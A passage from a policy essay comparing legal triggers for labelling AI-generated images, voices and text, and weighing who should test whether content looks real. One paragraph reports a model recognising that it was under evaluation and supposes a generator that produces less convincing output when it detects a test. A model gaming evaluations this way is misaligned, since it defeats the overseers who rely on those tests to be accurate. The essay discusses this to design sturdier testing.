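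A perceptual trigger also doesn't need a list of technologies. Congress wrote its definition of "indistinguishable" in 2003, before today's image generators existed, and it covers their output without amendment. A statute that listed particular programs or methods would have gone out of date several times since. The European deep-fake rule has less of this advantage because it also requires that AI made or altered the content.

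### Finding the convincing fakes

A perceptual trigger covers the output that inspectors are worst at spotting. Suppose a regulator's staff look through 1,000 unlabelled AI pictures, of which 400 are crude and 600 look real. They will notice most of the crude ones, which don't need a label, and miss most of the 600 that do. As generators improve, more pictures will need a label and the staff will find a smaller share of them.

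Other laws have the same difficulty. Good forged banknotes are harder to spot than bad ones, but the law bans both. Investigators can use complaints and company records to identify convincing fakes. A woman who finds a forged intimate image of herself knows it is forged however real it looks, and people who live near a square know that it is dry when a fake picture shows it flooded. Once they have shown that the picture is fake, a court can consider whether it looks real.

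This reply works less well when there is nobody to complain. If a company invents a satisfied customer and generates her portrait, no real person will recognize herself and object. A regulator needs provenance marks or detection software to find such pictures, so a perceptual trigger isn't enough on its own.

### What India asks of detectors

India's rules require large platforms to use automated tools or other suitable means to check whether users have declared synthetic material correctly. In a submission on the draft rules, the human rights organization WITNESS (2025) asked the government to withdraw this requirement because AI detection "is not an exact science", but the government kept it.

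*India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (WITNESS, 2026) reports that detectors in WITNESS's own benchmark gave inconsistent results across file types, media and contexts, and made significant numbers of errors in both directions. They could flag authentic footage of human rights abuses as synthetic while missing sophisticated fakes. India's rules don't require platforms to notify users of such a mistake or let them challenge it. It is also safer for a platform to remove too much than too little, because it can lose its legal protection for what users post if it knowingly allows synthetic material that breaks the rules, and it has only three hours to obey a takedown order, or two for intimate images.

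Even a fairly accurate detector would cause this problem on a large platform. Suppose users upload a million files a day, 5% of them synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of the synthetic files while wrongly flagging 2% of the authentic ones. It would flag 45,000 synthetic files and 19,000 authentic ones, so about 30% of its flags would be wrong.

False alarms can also discredit real evidence. Tech Policy Press describes an authentic photograph of a protest in Tehran that someone had altered with an editing tool. People then used detection against those it should have protected. A record of the edit and its source would have let others verify the original photograph.

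Most of this criticism is about detectors and would apply equally to an origin trigger that relied on them. WITNESS wants companies that build AI tools to embed provenance marks when their tools create or alter something, using open standards that work across platforms. India's rules require an identifier that shows which company's service handled the material, but they don't require a record of what the AI did to it.

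### A duty that changes without notice

Suppose a travel agency posts an AI picture of a beach every month, always using the same prompt. In March most viewers recognize the picture as artificial, so the agency doesn't have to label it. In April the developer updates the image generator and the new picture looks real, so the agency has to label it. An old picture can also stop requiring a label when viewers learn to recognize its flaws.

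A legislature would want this to some extent, because the duty expands without an amendment as deception gets easier. The law can also avoid disputes over old pictures by judging them only by how they looked to people on the day of publication. Origin triggers aren't completely fixed either. Under the European marking duty, the European Commission expects providers to keep adapting their marks as technology advances, but an AI picture that needs a mark in March still needs one in April.

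The travel agency also has to work out how strangers will see its picture. It knows that the beach is artificial, so it can't look at the picture as they do, and it can't afford to survey 400 people before every post. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) advises businesses to document the audience they intend to reach and the channels they expect content to travel through. If a business designs something for people to copy and share, the foreseeable audience is much wider, and it is harder to rule out viewers who would believe it.

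A perception trigger will sometimes surprise even careful companies. Reed Smith notes that a realistic synthetic voiceover may need disclosure even if the person whose voice it copies has fully approved it. The trigger depends on what listeners would think, and they don't know about the approval.

Publishers who are in doubt can add a label, which usually takes one line of text, although an early draft of India's rules would have required the visible label to cover 10% of the content. But if cautious publishers label everything, harmless pictures get labels too, and the main reason for using a perceptual trigger was to avoid that.

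Unpredictability is a less serious problem for crimes like publishing a forged intimate image. Someone who isn't sure whether a forgery would fool a reasonable person can choose not to publish it, and the lack of consent is warning enough. Unpredictability is hardest on advertisers, film-makers and others who have legitimate reasons to publish realistic AI content.

### Leaving a flaw on purpose

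A maker might try to escape the duty by leaving a small flaw in a picture, such as a sixth finger on a man at the edge of a crowd. This could work well if an expert decides whether the flaw shows that the picture is AI-made, because experts look for errors that most viewers miss. If ordinary viewers decide, the flaw helps the maker only when they notice it. The picture then deceives fewer of them, and a flaw that everyone notices serves much the same purpose as a label.

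Numerical thresholds are easier to exploit. If a law applies when at least half of viewers think a picture is real, a maker can test ten versions and publish one that fools 48%. The law won't apply, even though nearly half of the audience will believe the picture. A lower threshold would protect more people, but the maker could aim just below that too.

A company could do something similar with a whole generator by giving its default images a glossy finish that people recognize as a sign of AI, but that any user could remove with a few words in the prompt. Testing a skilled user's most convincing images, as in the specimen test, would expose this. But someone who reposts a single picture can still crop out the man with six fingers, and the public then sees a convincing fake that its original maker had no duty to label.

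### When nearly everything passes

As generators improve, testing for realism becomes less useful. Suppose a regulator tests 100 unlabelled AI pictures posted as photographs. If 50 look real to viewers, the test exempts the other 50 from labelling, but if 98 look real, the regulator has paid for 100 tests to exempt two. Requiring a label on every AI picture presented as a photograph would be cheaper. That rule is an origin trigger limited to one style.

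Readers usually do little better than guessing when they judge whether AI wrote a short text, so a rule for AI text that "reads as if a person wrote it" would already cover most competent AI writing. The European disclosure rule for text on matters of public interest avoids this pointless test because it depends on whether AI generated the text.

However, a perceptual trigger also depends on a picture's subject and setting, and better generators don't change that. Even a flawless picture of a flying sphinx won't fool anyone, and neither will a flood in a disaster film. Saturation is therefore a bigger problem for triggers about authorship than for triggers about authenticity. If all of a generator's pictures look like photographs, a test of whether viewers can tell who or what made them no longer separates one picture from another, but a test of whether viewers would believe the event happened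 still does.

### The same content under four triggers

The table applies four simplified rules to the same content. The perceptual and origin rules require a label or mark, and the table's perceptual rule also covers fakes made without AI. An *identity trigger* depends on whether the content shows a recognizable person, and the table's identity rule bans showing someone without their consent. A *harm trigger* depends on whether the content injures someone.

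| Content | Perceptual | Origin | Identity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing AI picture of a flooded square | Yes | Yes | No | If someone suffers a loss |
| The same picture with purple water | No | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Convincing flood picture made with ordinary editing software | Yes | No | No | If someone suffers a loss |
| Realistic AI copy of an actor's voice, made with permission | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
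| Obviously artificial AI video of a real singer, made without permission | No | Yes | Yes | If it damages the singer's reputation or income |

No alternative covers quite the same content as the perceptual rule. The origin rule comes closest for convincing AI output, but it also covers the purple flood and leaves out the picture made with ordinary software.

### Marking whatever AI makes

The European Union's machine-readable marking duty has applied to new generative systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market since 2 December. A voluntary code of practice for carrying out the duty calls for at least two kinds of mark on most content, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself (PPC Land, 2026). Text can't carry the metadata, so providers watermark passages longer than 200 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). They must also offer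 a way to detect their marks, free by default. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its model Claude.

California's AI Transparency Act started to apply on the same day in August. It covers only images, video and audio from publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* (2026). Providers must supply a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure with their name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

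China has required labels on AI content since 1 September 2025. *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test* (Bhatia, 2026), an article for a company that sells deepfake detection, describes two kinds, one that viewers can see and one in the file's metadata.

An origin trigger avoids several of the problems with a perception trigger. A provider knows that its generator is an AI system and doesn't have to predict how people will perceive the output. A visible flaw, such as a sixth finger, doesn't exempt an image, and the rule still works if every picture looks real. Marks on AI output also help investigators find convincing fakes, provided that the marks survive.

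Marks on AI content often don't reach the viewer. Bhatia says that metadata can disappear when a platform re-encodes an upload, even if nobody tries to remove it. BasisPoint Insight's *India's Proposed AI Labelling Rules Won't Stop Deepfakes* describes content passing through WhatsApp, a screenshot, Instagram and YouTube, and raises the question of where the label would survive. Watermarks may last longer, but a forger can choose a generator whose maker ignores the law. The European system also isn't finished. Technical standards for marking and for making detectors work together were still in preparation on 2 December, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Even when a mark survives, someone scrolling past the flood picture won't see it unless their app displays it or they check.

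A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a picture is authentic. From 2028, California will address part of this problem by imposing hidden-disclosure duties on makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders. People with genuine photographs should then have better evidence of where the photographs came from.

Origin triggers also have trouble with trivial edits. When Meta introduced "Made with AI" labels, users objected to them on pictures with only minor edits, and BasisPoint Insight says the company hastily changed the wording to "AI Info". The European marking duty exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the original. The European Commission lets providers skip the mark for red-eye removal, grammar correction, translation and even colorizing black-and-white pictures. It does require a mark for summaries, and for removing a person from a photograph if that changes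 the photograph's meaning.

That condition brings back some of the uncertainty of a perceptual trigger. Suppose a tourist uses AI to remove a stranger from a beach photograph, and a newspaper uses the same tool to remove an adviser from a photograph of a president's meeting. Only the second edit is likely to change what the picture conveys about events, but the company that supplies the tool can't easily tell the two apart, so it will probably mark both. WITNESS argues that rules should move beyond "AI or not-AI" and focus on how people create, disclose and use content. A record of each edit would serve this purpose better than a single AI label, though viewers would have to take the time to read it.

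### Is the person recognizable?

China's top court has adopted an identity trigger. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) published an opinion telling judges how to apply existing law in disputes about AI (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Under Article 4, anyone who uses AI to make a digital figure in which a real person is recognizable, and uses or publishes it without consent, infringes that person's rights unless another law allows it. A similar rule covers people who train a system on someone's voice without consent to produce a recognizable imitation. Bhatia points out that the opinion isn't a binding judicial interpretation and that its announcement gives no starting date.

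This trigger can apply even when nobody mistakes the figure for real, and labelling the figure as AI doesn't replace consent. In the voice experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners usually matched a clone to the original speaker, while a separate group recognized most clones as AI. So a clone can be recognizable as a particular person even when most people can tell it is artificial.

This rule can protect the person shown even if viewers get no better at spotting fakes. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) quotes Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, making a related point about protecting consumers: "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception."

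Perception still matters, because someone has to decide whether the person is recognizable, and Article 4 doesn't specify who. A teacher's cloned voice, for example, may be recognizable only to former pupils. But technical progress affects whether a person is recognizable less than it affects whether people can spot AI, and a court can ask people who know the teacher.

The obvious way to evade an identity trigger is to blend a face until it no longer clearly belongs to anyone. Bhatia warns that a fraudulent advertisement could do this and still suggest a celebrity through a caption, a logo and a familiar setting. This evasion has limits, since the Beijing Internet Court held in March 2026 that an unauthorized AI face swap was still unlawful after someone had modified the image. But an identity trigger doesn't cover the flood picture, which shows no recognizable person, or an invented customer.

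The European Union now also has a ban based mainly on identity and consent, which took effect on 2 December. The provision, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), bans AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The word "realistic" still depends on perception, but the material doesn't have to be indistinguishable from an authentic recording. This fits the harm better than the American wording does, because a realistic sexual image can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake.

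### Waiting for harm

A harm trigger lets the law ignore most trivial edits and harmless fantasy, and it can also cover fakes made without AI. The Chinese opinion includes examples of harm triggers alongside its identity rule. Using a recognizable clone to make false statements that lower someone's standing is an injury to reputation. According to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), buyers may receive punitive damages if a seller uses AI to impersonate a celebrity and this amounts to fraud.

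A court can often establish this kind of deception without an experiment. If a buyer paid for a face cream because an AI clone of an actor recommended it, the court can consider the advertisement, the payment and the buyer's account of why they bought it. It doesn't have to know what percentage of the public would have believed the clone.

However, harm triggers usually apply late. A label could warn people about the flood picture before they cancel a trip or drive home to rescue their furniture, while compensation comes afterwards, if they can find whoever posted the picture. Courts can sometimes act sooner. Xinhua reports that a person facing serious and irreversible harm from a fake can ask a Chinese court for an injunction. But that person first has to discover the fake, and under Article 7 of the opinion, a company whose AI generated it is liable only if it doesn't act promptly after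 receiving notice.

A harm trigger that also requires intent covers even fewer cases. Someone may post the flood picture as a joke and cause a panic without meaning to, and a person who shares it may believe it's real. The European deep-fake rule avoids this problem because its labelling duty doesn't depend on the publisher's motives.

Some harms are also too diffuse for anyone to bring a case. The law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog propose a test for "AI slop" based on how little effort someone put into AI output, how much work it shifts to recipients and whether it degrades the field it enters. As ComplexDiscovery explains, this could catch a polished report that nobody will vouch for, which a test of quality would miss. But each part of the test is a matter of degree, so a legislature would have to set thresholds, as it would with a perceptual trigger.

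### Dividing the duties

The best trigger depends partly on who has the duty, because each party knows different things. The provider of an image generator knows that its pictures come from AI but not where they will appear, so an origin trigger suits it. People know whether they agreed to have their face or voice cloned, so consent is a practical basis for a claim. The publisher knows the subject and the setting, so it is the only one of the three that can sensibly decide whether the flood picture needs a visible label.

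For that decision, a legislature could replace the perceptual test with a simpler rule that requires a label on any AI-made picture, video or recording that presents a plausible event as if it had happened. The publisher of the flood picture would need to consider what it shows and how the post presents it, but wouldn't have to estimate how many viewers would notice a sixth finger. The rule would cover some crude fakes that fool almost nobody, and people would still dispute what counts as satire and what is plausible. It would also need an exception for minor edits. But it would keep the perceptual trigger's main advantage, sparing obvious fantasy, without requiring a new experiment every time a generator improves.

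## Who should run the test?

A legislature that keeps a perceptual trigger has to decide who runs the test. Most measurements now come from universities, nonprofits and companies with a commercial interest, none of which can make findings that bind a publisher.

### What a tester needs

A tester shouldn't gain or lose from the result. Small design choices, such as the length of the practice round, can change the result, so a tester who prefers one result can often get it without doing anything dishonest.

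The tester also needs the version of the system that the public will use, preferably some weeks before release. Suppose a company updates its image generator every three months and a test takes two. If the tester starts on release day, the result will arrive only a month before that version is replaced.

The requests and pictures have to stay secret until the test is over, or a company could tune its generator to them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly made tasks for a similar reason when testing what AI models can do. A tester could use new pictures for each verdict and keep a separate secret set to track change over time.

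The panel should resemble the people the law protects. The tester should publish the questions and answers, and the pictures once they are no longer in use. A statute must specify whether the finding settles the matter, shifts the burden of proof or only counts as evidence.

Here is a rough comparison of the candidates:

| Candidate | Independent of the result? | Access before release? | Secret items? | Representative panel? | Published methods? | Legal authority? |
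|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and publishers | No | Developers, yes | Not from themselves | If they pay for one | Seldom | They make the first assessment |
| Regulators | Mostly | If the law lets them demand it | Yes | If they pay for one | Usually | Yes |
| Measurement institutes | Yes | By agreement | Yes | If they add one | Yes | Only if a statute gives it |
| Experts in court | Each side hires its own | Seldom | Yes | Often | To the court | Through the judgment |
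| Academics and nonprofits | Mostly | Seldom | Until publication | Seldom | Yes | No |
| Sellers of detection | No | Seldom | Yes | Sometimes | In part | No |

A tester also has to decide how hard to try. OpenAI distinguishes tests that draw out a system's strongest performance from tests that compare systems under identical conditions, and wants every report to state which kind was run. It cites hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which a tenfold increase in the model's computing budget improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was only a lower bound on what the model could do. A test that gives a skilled user a dozen attempts at each picture has the same limitation. Viewers who can recognize the best of 12 as AI output may not recognize the best of 50, so a verdict of "distinguishable" should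 always state the number of attempts.

Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising the test in 52% of samples from an evaluation for deliberate underperformance, though it still answered correctly. A company that wanted to avoid a labelling duty could make its image generator produce glossier, less convincing pictures whenever a request looked like part of a test. The tester should therefore use ordinary accounts and requests like those of real users. European authorities could do this under the EU's market surveillance regulation, which already lets them acquire product samples under a cover identity.

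### Who has to prove what in Europe

In the European Union, the companies make the first assessment themselves. The European Commission says a provider that leaves out the notice on its chatbot because the AI is obvious must "assess and demonstrate" that it is. *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, also places the burden on the provider.

Suppose an insurer surveys 80 customers who have used its help-desk chatbot, and 72 of them (90%) knew that it was AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 95%. It is debatable whether that leaves "almost no doubt", but the provider bears the burden of proof, so it must give the notice if the survey is inconclusive. Because the notice is cheap, hardly any provider would pay for a better survey to avoid it. In most cases, the burden of proof would therefore lead chatbot providers to give the notice without running a test.

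The European Commission also leaves the first judgment on deep fakes to the publisher, as the user of the AI system. The publisher assesses, case by case, whether a picture closely resembles its subject and whether it belongs to an evidently artistic or satirical work. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to demonstrate that a chatbot is obviously an AI, but it doesn't ask publishers for similar proof that a picture is not a deep fake. An authority that wanted to fine the publisher of the flood picture would presumably have to show that the picture would falsely appear authentic, so an inconclusive survey would help the publisher.

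The EU's voluntary code of practice doesn't fill this gap. Companies that sign it can more easily show that they mark and label content properly, while those that don't can expect more requests for information. Orrick notes that the code doesn't address the chatbot duty. Its measures for deep fakes, such as where the label goes and how long it stays on screen, help a publisher who has already decided that a label is necessary.

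Self-assessment lets developers test a new version before release, and lets publishers use what they know about their audience. But both have a stake in the result, which may lead them to favor either answer. A company that sells synthetic voices may advertise that nobody can tell them from human ones, then tell a regulator that the difference is obvious. Requiring companies to register a test's design in advance and keep every result would make it harder for them to run five surveys and submit the most convenient one.

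### Regulators

Several authorities enforce the European rules. The European Commission says its AI Office is responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, a national authority is responsible instead. Deep fakes will nearly always go to national authorities too, because the AI Office handles them only when the company that made both the model and the system also publishes the deep fake. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

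These authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Residents of the town in the flood picture could complain without showing that they had lost money. But the 27 member states have no common test, so one authority might survey 400 people while another asks three officials for their opinion, and the same video could count as a deep fake in Spain but not in Denmark.

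The European Commission could reduce that risk without changing the AI Act by recommending a standard survey in the next version of its guidelines. It has promised to review them in light of practical experience and has asked national authorities and researchers to contribute. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could still reject the method.

South Korea has fewer bodies to coordinate. The Ministry of Science and ICT wrote the guidelines and can investigate suspected breaches. But it must also develop the country's AI industry, a goal that the title of the AI Basic Act lists before establishing trust. Since the ministry has to promote Korean video generators and also decide whether their output is difficult to distinguish from reality, it would do better to have another body run the test.

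Of the candidates, only regulators and courts have the legal authority. But regulators are less suited to running the experiment, because recruiting viewers and matching photographs is specialist work. A regulator that designed the test, ran it and then imposed the fine would also have nobody to catch its mistakes.

### Measurement institutes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, launched an evaluation called NIST GenAI in 2024. In its pilot, some teams entered generators designed to produce text that would pass as human, and others entered software designed to tell AI text from human text. NIST, as a neutral body, supplied the tasks and scored every team in the same way, which is much of what a perceptual test needs.

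However, the pilot was a contest between computer systems, so its scores can't establish what an ordinary reader would notice. The British Home Office's Deepfake Detection Challenge, also from 2024, focused on software too. Software and readers can perform very differently, as they did on the GPT-5 answers that Zhao and colleagues tested.

An institute like NIST could add a panel of viewers to the same tasks. It would be harder to decide which observer to use as the standard and where to set the pass mark. Whether a law should protect the average adult or the most easily fooled tenth of the audience is a political choice that engineers have no special competence to make.

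### Courts and their experts

In court, each side can hire a survey expert and attack the other's methods, which exposes errors that a single tester might miss. The judge can also consider the picture in the setting where people saw it. But two competent experts can produce very different numbers, as in the red soda can example, and the judge then has to choose between methods that few judges have studied. Appointing a neutral expert would help but would cost more.

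Courts are also slow, and they hear only the disputes that someone brings. They suit a case about one picture that has already caused trouble, but they can't tell a developer whether the generator it plans to release next month will need labels.

### Academics, nonprofits and companies with a product

Academic groups have produced most of the evidence on whether people can tell AI output from human work, and they usually publish enough for others to recalculate the results. Their experiments are less useful as official tests because many recruit whoever is available, such as students or website visitors, and the generator is often out of date by the time a paper appears. Nonprofits can be quicker, and Epoch AI's comparison of early and recent image models addresses the trend over time more directly than most academic papers. Neither group can require a company to provide an unreleased system,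 and no publisher has to act on their findings.

Companies publish similar studies, some with samples that few university groups could afford. But Microsoft, which ran the large image quiz, also offers image generation, and Deezer, which commissioned the survey behind the 97% figure for music, promotes detection software. Firms that sell detection or identity checks also have a stake in the results, since their products seem more necessary if people can't tell AI output from human work.

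Data from companies would still be useful. A regulator could accept a company's survey as evidence if the company published the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and every item. Under that rule, Deezer would have had to report how often people called the AI songs human and how often they called the human song AI, and readers could have ignored the 97% figure.

### What outside evaluators of AI safety may see and publish

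Companies have recently started to give outside evaluators much more access, but to study dangerous behavior by AI systems rather than human perception. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not holding shares in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

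Redactions can leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

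OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms from the assessor's side:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
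- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.
- OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

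Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-level access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors. He also quotes terms from Apollo Research under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the deal.

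A perceptual test needs far less access than a test for dangerous behavior. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators can't just test the finished model shortly before release, because some of the worst risks arise while the company is using it internally. That is a good argument for tests of dangerous behavior, but the public doesn't see pictures that stay inside the company, so it can't mistake them for photographs. A perceptual tester therefore needs only the finished model's output and the settings that users will get.

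The case for redacting the results is weak. A finding that 52% of viewers took a generator's pictures for photographs reveals nothing about how the company trained it. The tester could agree to say nothing about an unreleased model until release day and then publish everything. There is little reason to give the company extra time after that. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for its assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but delaying the results of a perception test would only mean more unlabelled pictures.

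A statute should copy the bans on payment and shareholding and the right to report what a company refused, but not the company's control over staff and access. Because these agreements are voluntary, a company that dislikes one verdict could decline to arrange another test.

### Dividing the work

No single candidate meets all the criteria, so the most practical arrangement is to divide the work. The legislature would choose the reference observer and the threshold. A public body, such as the EU AI Office or a measurement institute, would write the rest of the protocol. Accredited laboratories would then test the systems, and courts would decide cases about individual items.

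In Europe, Article 84 of the AI Act already gives some of this a legal basis. It provides for testing facilities that support the market surveillance authorities and give them independent technical advice. The Act doesn't specifically require these facilities to test human perception, but such a body could develop the protocol and check the laboratories. For example, it could send every laboratory the same 200 pictures once a year and suspend any whose results were far from the rest. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

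If developers chose their own laboratory, they would favor the one whose verdicts suited them. They could instead pay a fee to the public body, which would assign a laboratory at random. The result should create a presumption that either side could challenge in court with better evidence, since even a well-designed test is sometimes wrong.

The specimen test for an image generator would be inexpensive, perhaps €15,000 in total. Paying 200 participants €5 each would cost €1,000. A skilled user spending 20 minutes on each of 100 requests would need about 33 hours, and confirming the origin of 100 photographs at half an hour each would take another 50. At €60 an hour, that work would add about €5,000. Analysis, accreditation and overheads would account for the rest. Testing 50 generators four times a year would then cost €3 million, a fifth of the maximum fixed fine for one large company under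 the European transparency rules.

The money would pay for testing only generators backed by a company. Anyone can download an open-weight image model, retrain it on amateur snapshots and share the result. A forger would use one of these retrained versions, and no laboratory could keep up with thousands of them.

Delay is another drawback. A laboratory might finish a test in a few weeks, but agreeing on the protocol could take years, as standards often do. The public body would also have to revise the protocol whenever a new kind of output appeared, such as live video calls with a cloned face.

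The most serious objection is that the laboratories would test whole generators, and current legal duties seldom depend on the result of such a test. The American, Indian and European rules on images depend on whether a particular item looks real, and in Europe also on its audience and setting. Certifying a generator therefore wouldn't settle a case about the flood picture. Among the European duties that depend on what people perceive, the chatbot duty does concern a whole system, but the burden of proof there makes testing largely unnecessary.

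A legislature could answer this by creating a duty that depends on the generator, like the one in the specimen test. Without such a duty, the laboratories could still run standard surveys on single items for regulators and courts. A laboratory that was picked by a judge from an official list and used a protocol neither side had designed would be more credible than two hired experts. It could also begin work within days of a complaint.
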